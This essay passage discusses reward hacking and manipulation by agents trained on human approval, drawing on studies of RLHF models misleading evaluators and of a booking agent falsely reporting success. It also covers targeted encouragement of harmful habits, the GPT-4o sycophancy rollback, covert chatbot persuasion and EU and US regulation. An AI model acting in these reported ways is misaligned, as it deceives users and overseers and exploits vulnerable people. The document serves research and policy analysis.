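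Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction for language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They consider fooling people harder and more harmful than fooling a predictor. It is harder because the model observes only the predictor's scores, never the judgments of the people who will later evaluate it. It is more harmful because, when only the predictor is fooled, people can still recognise a bad output and reject it.

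### What happened to systems trained on approval

In a classic case of an agent fooling human judges, a simulated claw only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described the case and warned that training from human preferences works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. This is a single anecdote, with no figures on how often it happened, but it shows that an agent with no concept of a judge can still deceive one if attempts that look right from the camera earn more reward.

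Wen and colleagues tested whether language models learn to do this as well. In one task, the models chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice. The reward came from a predictor of human approval, either a general one or one fitted to judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, the models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward imitated human judges, who mostly tried a few simple cases. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

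| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general predictor | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specific predictor | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully selected quotations, and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, a program passed every test the judges thought of but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's earlier attempt had passed 58.3%, but it had a mistake that was easy to spot.

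In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems that weaken these results as evidence. The predictors never saw the stories, so they could not tell which answers were right. The model saw only the beginning of each story, which made about 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. It could hardly learn to be right more often, so it could earn more reward mainly by arguing better.

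The critics then reran the story task with the general predictor, a newer model and the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judging or retrain the models for the other two settings. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, as about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

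The original judges accepted more wrong answers after training, so training on a flawed reward can make errors more convincing. But the experiment no longer shows that this happens when the model has a fair chance of being right. The correction supports the objection that actually improving is sometimes the easier way to earn approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of an error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

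In a therapy-like setting, the team made only some users likely to reward encouragement of harmful habits. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The model already had safety training, but in the main experiments the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change.

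The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable in this way, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that a model can easily find them if they exist.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a perception term to a game-playing agent's reward can likewise weaken the influence of the task reward, even if the task reward itself stays the same.

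The small group of users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

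Newer results cast doubt on whether approval is the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came after preference training, during a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

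A model's flattery is therefore not good evidence that somebody rewarded flattery. But the study covers training on preferences between pairs of answers, and optimising directly for users' thumbs-up ratings could have a larger effect.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge. They used instructions, with no extra training, to create four versions of one model. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

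Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect on average, and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other. A reward based on these ratings would have counted against the most accurate version.

However, the ratings and accuracy scores come from different tasks, so people did not knowingly choose wrong answers. They may have disliked the accurate version's manner. The two sycophantic versions also did no better than the ordinary one, although with about 50 people per version, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Perhaps flattery beyond a small amount doesn't help. In a separate experiment, people revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not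 clearly differ between versions.

### What carries over to games

Game-playing agents have the same incentive, because it comes from the reward and not from language. The Pong result shows that a game agent can exploit a predictor. This may be more likely in games, because agents often train on tens of thousands of games while the predictor has data from only a few dozen people. In Chef's Hat, for example, the network that estimated players' traits learned from games with 28 people. An agent that plays the same person repeatedly could also learn what that particular person rewards, as the language model did with the 2% of users.

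Other parts of the evidence apply less well to game-playing agents. An agent that can only play cards can't invent statistics or lie about a booking, and its opponents can see every discard. Giving it speech or gestures, as Barros suggested for Chef's Hat, would make it easier to judge but would also let it flatter people. An agent that learns a game from scratch hasn't picked up sycophancy from human writing, though one built on a language model probably has.

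Another advantage of games is that the score is exact and easy to compute. Language models often have no equally reliable task reward to compare with approval. But the score measures only competence, and even competence can get mixed up with players' impressions of the agent, as it did in the Chef's Hat rivalry score.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to measure the quality separately and keep that measurement out of the reward. A researcher could measure competence with games against a fixed set of opponents, and warmth by counting the coins the agent steals, including when the player is too far away to notice. If ratings rise during training while these measures stay flat, the training is improving players' impressions of the agent but not the quality itself. Enjoyment exists only in the player's experience, so the best check may be another sign of it, such as whether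 people choose to come back.

It is hard to build a good separate measure of a vague quality. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy scores change substantially depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. It also notes that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has checked against human opinion. General tests can also miss behaviour that appears only with certain people, as the standard tests did in Williams and colleagues' work.

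Testing the agent on new human judges works well against mistakes in the predictor. A handful of players would be enough to show that they don't like move C. Testing throughout training is better, because the predictor then learns about new behaviour as it appears. Christiano and colleagues did this in their main experiments. They also trained several predictors on different samples of the data and mostly asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. However, if all the predictors overrate the same move, they will agree about it, and this method won't select it for people to judge.

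New judges are much less useful when the agent misleads people, because they are likely to make the same mistake. The people who accepted wrong answers in the study by Wen and colleagues were new judges, and so were the users who liked OpenAI's update. A small panel can also miss the minority of players who are easy to exploit. If they make up 2% of players, a random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

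Another option is to cap the weight on the perception term. This limits how much task performance the agent can lose, as the bound for trust rewards showed, but it does not correct the predictor. In the example, the agent picks A when the weight is below 1/16 and C when it is above. No positive weight makes it pick B, because C has both a higher predicted rating and a higher win rate than B. A low weight therefore prevents the damage but also gives up the benefit.

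Designers can also limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from where it started, which keeps it closer to the behaviour that the predictor learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how large this distance should be. They measured it by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new policy makes every choice with the same probability as the old one and grows as the two diverge. With M comparisons to train the predictor, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

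√min(log M, K)

Moving further than about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no more real improvement and risks making things worse. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful distance but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but a large language model supplied the "true" preferences, so we don't yet know how well it describes human players. The formula also assumes those preferences are correct, so staying within the limit doesn't protect against players' own mistakes.

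The remedy that most directly addresses agents misleading players is to collect ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see the details of three products while the customer could not. When the team collected ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of customers' choices fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the team instead simulated what happened after the purchase and collected ratings only once the judge had seen the outcome, satisfaction and real value rose together.

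Because the simulation doesn't depend on the sales talk, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcomes by exaggerating, even if some of them are wrong. Language models played most of the customers and judges, but people in a follow-up study also made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained this way.

A designer could show players a replay with the agent's cards face up before asking them to rate how well it played, or ask them again after ten matches. This would catch a teammate whose clever-looking moves were useless. But the ratings would take longer to collect, and it would be harder to tell which of several hundred moves led to them. Players who got fed up and left after three matches would be missing from the later ratings, which could then be higher than the agent deserved.

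## When influencing a player becomes manipulation

A poker player who bluffs tries to make the others believe something false, but they can't fairly complain, because bluffing is part of the game. Deception alone therefore doesn't make it wrong to shape a player's perception. What the player agreed to and whether the effect outlasts the game matter more. In experiments outside games, covert influence was strong when people wanted help choosing a book and very weak on a question of economic policy. The law forbids only some kinds of influence, but it probably forbids European schools from using a robot like Tega, which learned from children's faces.

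### Four features of manipulation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation by an AI system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the existing proposals and found that they depend on four features. The strictest definition would require all of them:

- an incentive, meaning that influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training
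- intent, meaning that the system influences the person systematically, because this serves its objective
- covertness, meaning that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences
- harm, meaning that the influence leaves the person worse off

Of the signs of manipulation, an incentive is the easiest to check. Carroll and colleagues look at whether a system's actions can affect its reward by influencing the person. Rewarding an agent for how players perceive it creates this incentive deliberately, but the plate-carrying robot that feigned weakness had the incentive without such a reward. An agent may never learn to act on the incentive, and one whose reward ends with the match gains nothing from a habit that takes the player weeks to form. Some manipulation also occurs without an incentive, since a language model can learn it by imitating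 what people write.

Intent is much harder to establish in a trained agent. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an influence if we can understand the system as planning around how that influence affects its objective. The plate-carrying robot meets this definition because it calculated what the human would conclude. A Deep Q-Learning agent like those in Chef's Hat learns only estimates of future reward, so researchers can't easily find a belief about the player inside it. They could instead test whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose an agent praises players and they stay longer. If researchers retrain it with players who leave when praised, and it stops praising them, it was probably using praise to make the original players stay.

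Dropping intent from the definition would make it too broad, because an agent that upset a player with one random move during training might count as manipulative. Another option is to look at the designer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system can have an intention to manipulate based on its designer's intention, and that foreseeable harm might be enough, as in negligence. This is more complicated when the system acts independently of its designer, but a company that rewards an agent for keeping people playing can foresee that it will do so.

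Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. A game character who begs the player not to log off hides nothing and leaves the player free to go, so neither persuasion nor coercion quite fits.

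It is also unclear what a player has to be unaware of for influence to count as manipulation. A chess player may know that the opponent is a program but not that it adjusts its strength. Or the player may know both but not that the company chose the adjustments that sell the most subscriptions. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. That test works for a chatbot, but an agent that only plays cards can't give reasons.

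Harm is judged against what would have happened otherwise, and people can disagree about both that comparison and the values behind it. Someone who stays up late playing an appealing opponent might otherwise have slept or played a worse game. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves, which all manipulation causes by the paper's definition. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the result is bad for the person.

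### Bluffs, thrown games and rivals

A poker bluff can have all four features. A poker program earns more when opponents misread its hand, may calculate how they will respond, hides its cards and costs them money. Consent excuses the bluff. The other players don't know about this particular one, but they sat down knowing that people bluff, and they can bluff too. The false belief also concerns only the cards and usually ends with the hand, although the players don't get their money back.

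A player's consent to being influenced in a game has limits. Suppose the program learns that one player bets recklessly when angry, and provokes them into staying long after they had planned to leave. Agreeing to play poker doesn't obviously cover this, because the program is now influencing when the player leaves as well as how they play.

It is less clear whether secretly letting a child win, as the iCat chess robot sometimes did, is manipulation. The child agreed to a game of chess and probably assumed the robot was trying to win. The deception is kind, and adults often do the same for children. But a child who often wins this way may overestimate their ability, and can go on doing so until they play in a school tournament. Telling the child the robot will play an easier game would avoid the problem, though the win might then feel less satisfying. An adult who chooses "easy" from a menu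 has already agreed to a weaker opponent.

A rival tuned to keep someone playing has a different aim. A player may welcome a rival, or even ask for an annoying one, without agreeing to an opponent that learns which narrow defeats make them start another match at midnight. The Chef's Hat agent's reward did not depend on whether anyone kept playing, but a company could easily add that. The effects would then include lost sleep and time, and perhaps dwelling on a defeat the next day.

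### Matchmaking that keeps people playing

A company can also influence how long people play by choosing their opponents. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, designed a system to do this, using data from the game company Electronic Arts. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill. This one minimises churn risk, the chance that a player will stop playing for a certain period. In one of the company's games, the risk of stopping for at least seven days depended on the player's last three results:

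| Last three results | Churn risk |
|---|---|
| Two losses, then a win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Two wins, then a loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Suppose Maya has just lost twice, Ben has just won twice, and they play each other. Their combined risk is about 2.65 + 4.9 = 7.55 percentage points if Maya wins and 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8 if Ben wins. The system can't decide who wins, but it can estimate each player's chances from their skill. Ignoring draws, the expected risk is 8.2 points if the two are evenly matched and 7.9 if Maya has a 70% chance of winning. The system calculates this for every possible pair and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total, which makes Ben more likely to meet someone who will beat him.

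The researchers tested the idea in simulations based on 36.9 million real matches. They defined churn as not playing another match within eight hours. With 200 to 500 players waiting, the system kept between 0.3% and 0.9% more of them after one round than matching by skill did. With 100 players, it kept slightly fewer. The model used to choose the pairs also determined each simulated player's chance of quitting, so the test could not show whether real people would respond as predicted.

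Chen and colleagues calculated that the advantage would grow to about 15% for people who played 20 rounds. But about half of the simulated players stopped after each round, so very few would get that far. The benefit in a real game might be small, although a small percentage of a very large number of players can still be worth a lot to a company.

Ben agreed to play a stranger, and any matchmaking rule will affect whether he wins, but he probably assumed the rule was meant to give him a fair match. The effect on him may be only an extra half hour of play. It would be more serious if the company tuned the system to make him spend money, and the researchers point out that the system can use spending as its objective instead.

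### Characters that feign affection

A character in a romance game can declare love without manipulating the player. The player knows the story is fiction and chose it partly for the feelings it produces. Carroll and colleagues note that a broad definition of manipulation might wrongly include harmless cases, such as stories that play on people's emotions.

The player's consent covers less when the character addresses them personally, remembers their troubles and acts hurt when they want to leave. The player may know that the character is a program and still feel guilty about deleting it. If the character then asks for a paid gift as proof of affection, that guilt can cost the player real money. Reminding the player that they are talking to an AI would correct a false belief, but it might not do much about the guilt.

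### How well covert influence works

The best evidence on covert influence comes from conversations with chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

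The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so part of this gap may be due to how little it argued. The researchers conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. A game-playing agent gets opportunities more easily, since every match is another chance to affect how the player sees it.

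Covert influence was much stronger in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, and a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. In the table, "Correctly identified" is the share of the books each person named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

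| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective but harder to notice. The warning and labels did not clearly reduce its effect. When people learned afterwards which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so most people stood by their choice.

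The people in this experiment wanted a recommendation and probably had no strong feelings about most of the books. Someone meeting an unfamiliar opponent similarly has no earlier opinion of it to defend. The shopping result is therefore the more worrying of the two for games, although it came from a chatbot, which could talk to people, and neither experiment measured what people thought of the AI as a character.

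Influence can also last. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that after a month, about half the effect of persuasive conversations remained in Britain and about a third in the United States. The participants knew that they would be talking to an AI, so these figures apply to open persuasion.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which a language model had a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A game developer would similarly have to measure an agent's effect on players as well as count its suspicious actions, because an agent that rarely does anything suspicious could still have a large effect.

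### The case for shaping perception

An agent makes an impression on players even if nobody designs that impression. An agent trained only to win may seem cold or crushing to a beginner, and leaving that impression to chance is no more respectful to the player than designing it. Since some impression is unavoidable, there is a good argument for choosing one that helps the player.

Influencing players could help them in several ways. Rivalry seems to make basketball teams try a little harder, and a supportive robot may make a child less nervous about chess. Somebody who enjoys practising with an agent will probably practise more. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what students believe, so it would be useless if its designers removed every incentive to influence students.

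People already influence one another in this way. A tennis coach picks practice partners a student can barely beat, praises effort on a bad day and keeps some doubts private. Game designers make the first level easy and place a frightening enemy where it will have the most effect. Players can welcome this influence without knowing the details, and knowing them might spoil the experience. Just as someone who buys a ticket to a magic show has agreed to be fooled, someone who asks for an exciting opponent has agreed to quite a lot of influence.

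### Autonomy, children and money

The objection from autonomy is that even helpful manipulation bypasses a person's judgement. Prior consent answers much of this objection for adults, if they can change their minds later. But an agent that learns to make people want another match also changes the preference that would lead them to stop, so continuing to play is weak evidence that they consent. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. A player who wanted to play five hours a week and now plays twenty could then object, even if each match seemed like a good idea at the time.

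Children are less able to give this kind of consent. They may not understand that a robot's concern for them is part of its design, and all the children in the five-week iCat study felt they could count on the robot. Parents can agree on a child's behalf, but they would need to know what the robot is rewarded for and that it may lose on purpose, not just that it plays chess and encourages their child.

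Commercial incentives weaken the comparison with coaches. A coach who secretly let students win in order to sell more lessons would be wrong to do so, however much the students enjoyed them. A student can also ask a coach for an explanation, while a player usually can't find out what an agent's reward contains. A company whose income depends on playing time has a reason to ignore the player who wanted only five hours. This objection applies to the choice of reward, not to shaping perception in general, so it is much weaker against an agent that a player adjusts for themselves.

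### What EU law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

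The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from these bans, along with manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. A bluff or a thrown chess game would therefore be legal, but a rival that drove a vulnerable player into debt might not be. Under the Act, distorting behaviour can be either the objective or the effect, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that it had a different goal. It is still arguable whether the word "purposefully" covers techniques that an agent discovered by itself.

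Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. An opponent labelled "computer" would meet this requirement, but a bot with a human-sounding name that fills an empty place in an online match might not, especially if its developers trained it to seem human. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

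### US rules on companion chatbots

Several US states regulate chatbots that act as companions. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's followed on 1 January 2026. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out how the last three differ:

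| State | When users must learn that it is an AI | Limits on keeping minors engaged |
|---|---|---|
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled | None |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would think it human | No variable rewards to maximise engagement; no feigned distress when a user wants to leave |
| Washington | At the start and at least every three hours | No feigned distress when a user wants to leave; no excessive praise to create attachment, imitation romance or requests for purchases to keep the relationship going |

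All three laws exempt video game characters that can talk only about the game. A shopkeeper character may lose this exemption if it can also discuss the player's personal life. An agent that plays cards without speaking would fall outside California's and Washington's definitions, which require a natural-language interface. The laws also don't cover matchmaking tuned for retention, because it doesn't resemble a companion chatbot.

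Washington's list comes closest to the cases above. From January, it would be illegal there for a companion character to tell a child that it is lonely without them, or that it needs a paid gift to stay friends. Those limits would not cover the same behaviour towards an adult.

### Could a school still use a robot like Tega?

Tega's software inferred preschool children's mood and engagement from their faces, which would probably not be allowed in EU schools, at least outside research. The AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, but interprets this broadly to include facial expressions, voices and the way someone types. Its guidelines list a school inferring students' interest and attention as an example of a banned use (Wilson Sonsini,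 *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act*, 2025).

This ban applies even if no one is harmed, and parental consent is not among the exceptions. A robot used in a child's medical treatment might qualify for an exception, but it would be hard to argue that cheering up a class serves a medical or safety purpose.

Rewarding the robot for smiles might still count as emotion recognition, even if it never estimates happiness. Under the guidelines, observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, while concluding that they are happy is. But the guidelines also cover an expression once a system uses it to infer an emotion, and a regulator could reasonably suspect that the robot was counting smiles for that purpose. A safer design would use only events in the game. For example, a robot that offered help after a child had lost three pieces would not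 be using biometric data, even if its designers assumed that losing pieces makes children unhappy.

Researchers might still be able to repeat the Tega study, because the Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. But Tega relied on commercial face-reading software, so the exemption might not cover the whole system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

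At home, the same robot would fall outside the ban but count as a high-risk system, and the people using it would have to tell the family that it reads emotions. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).
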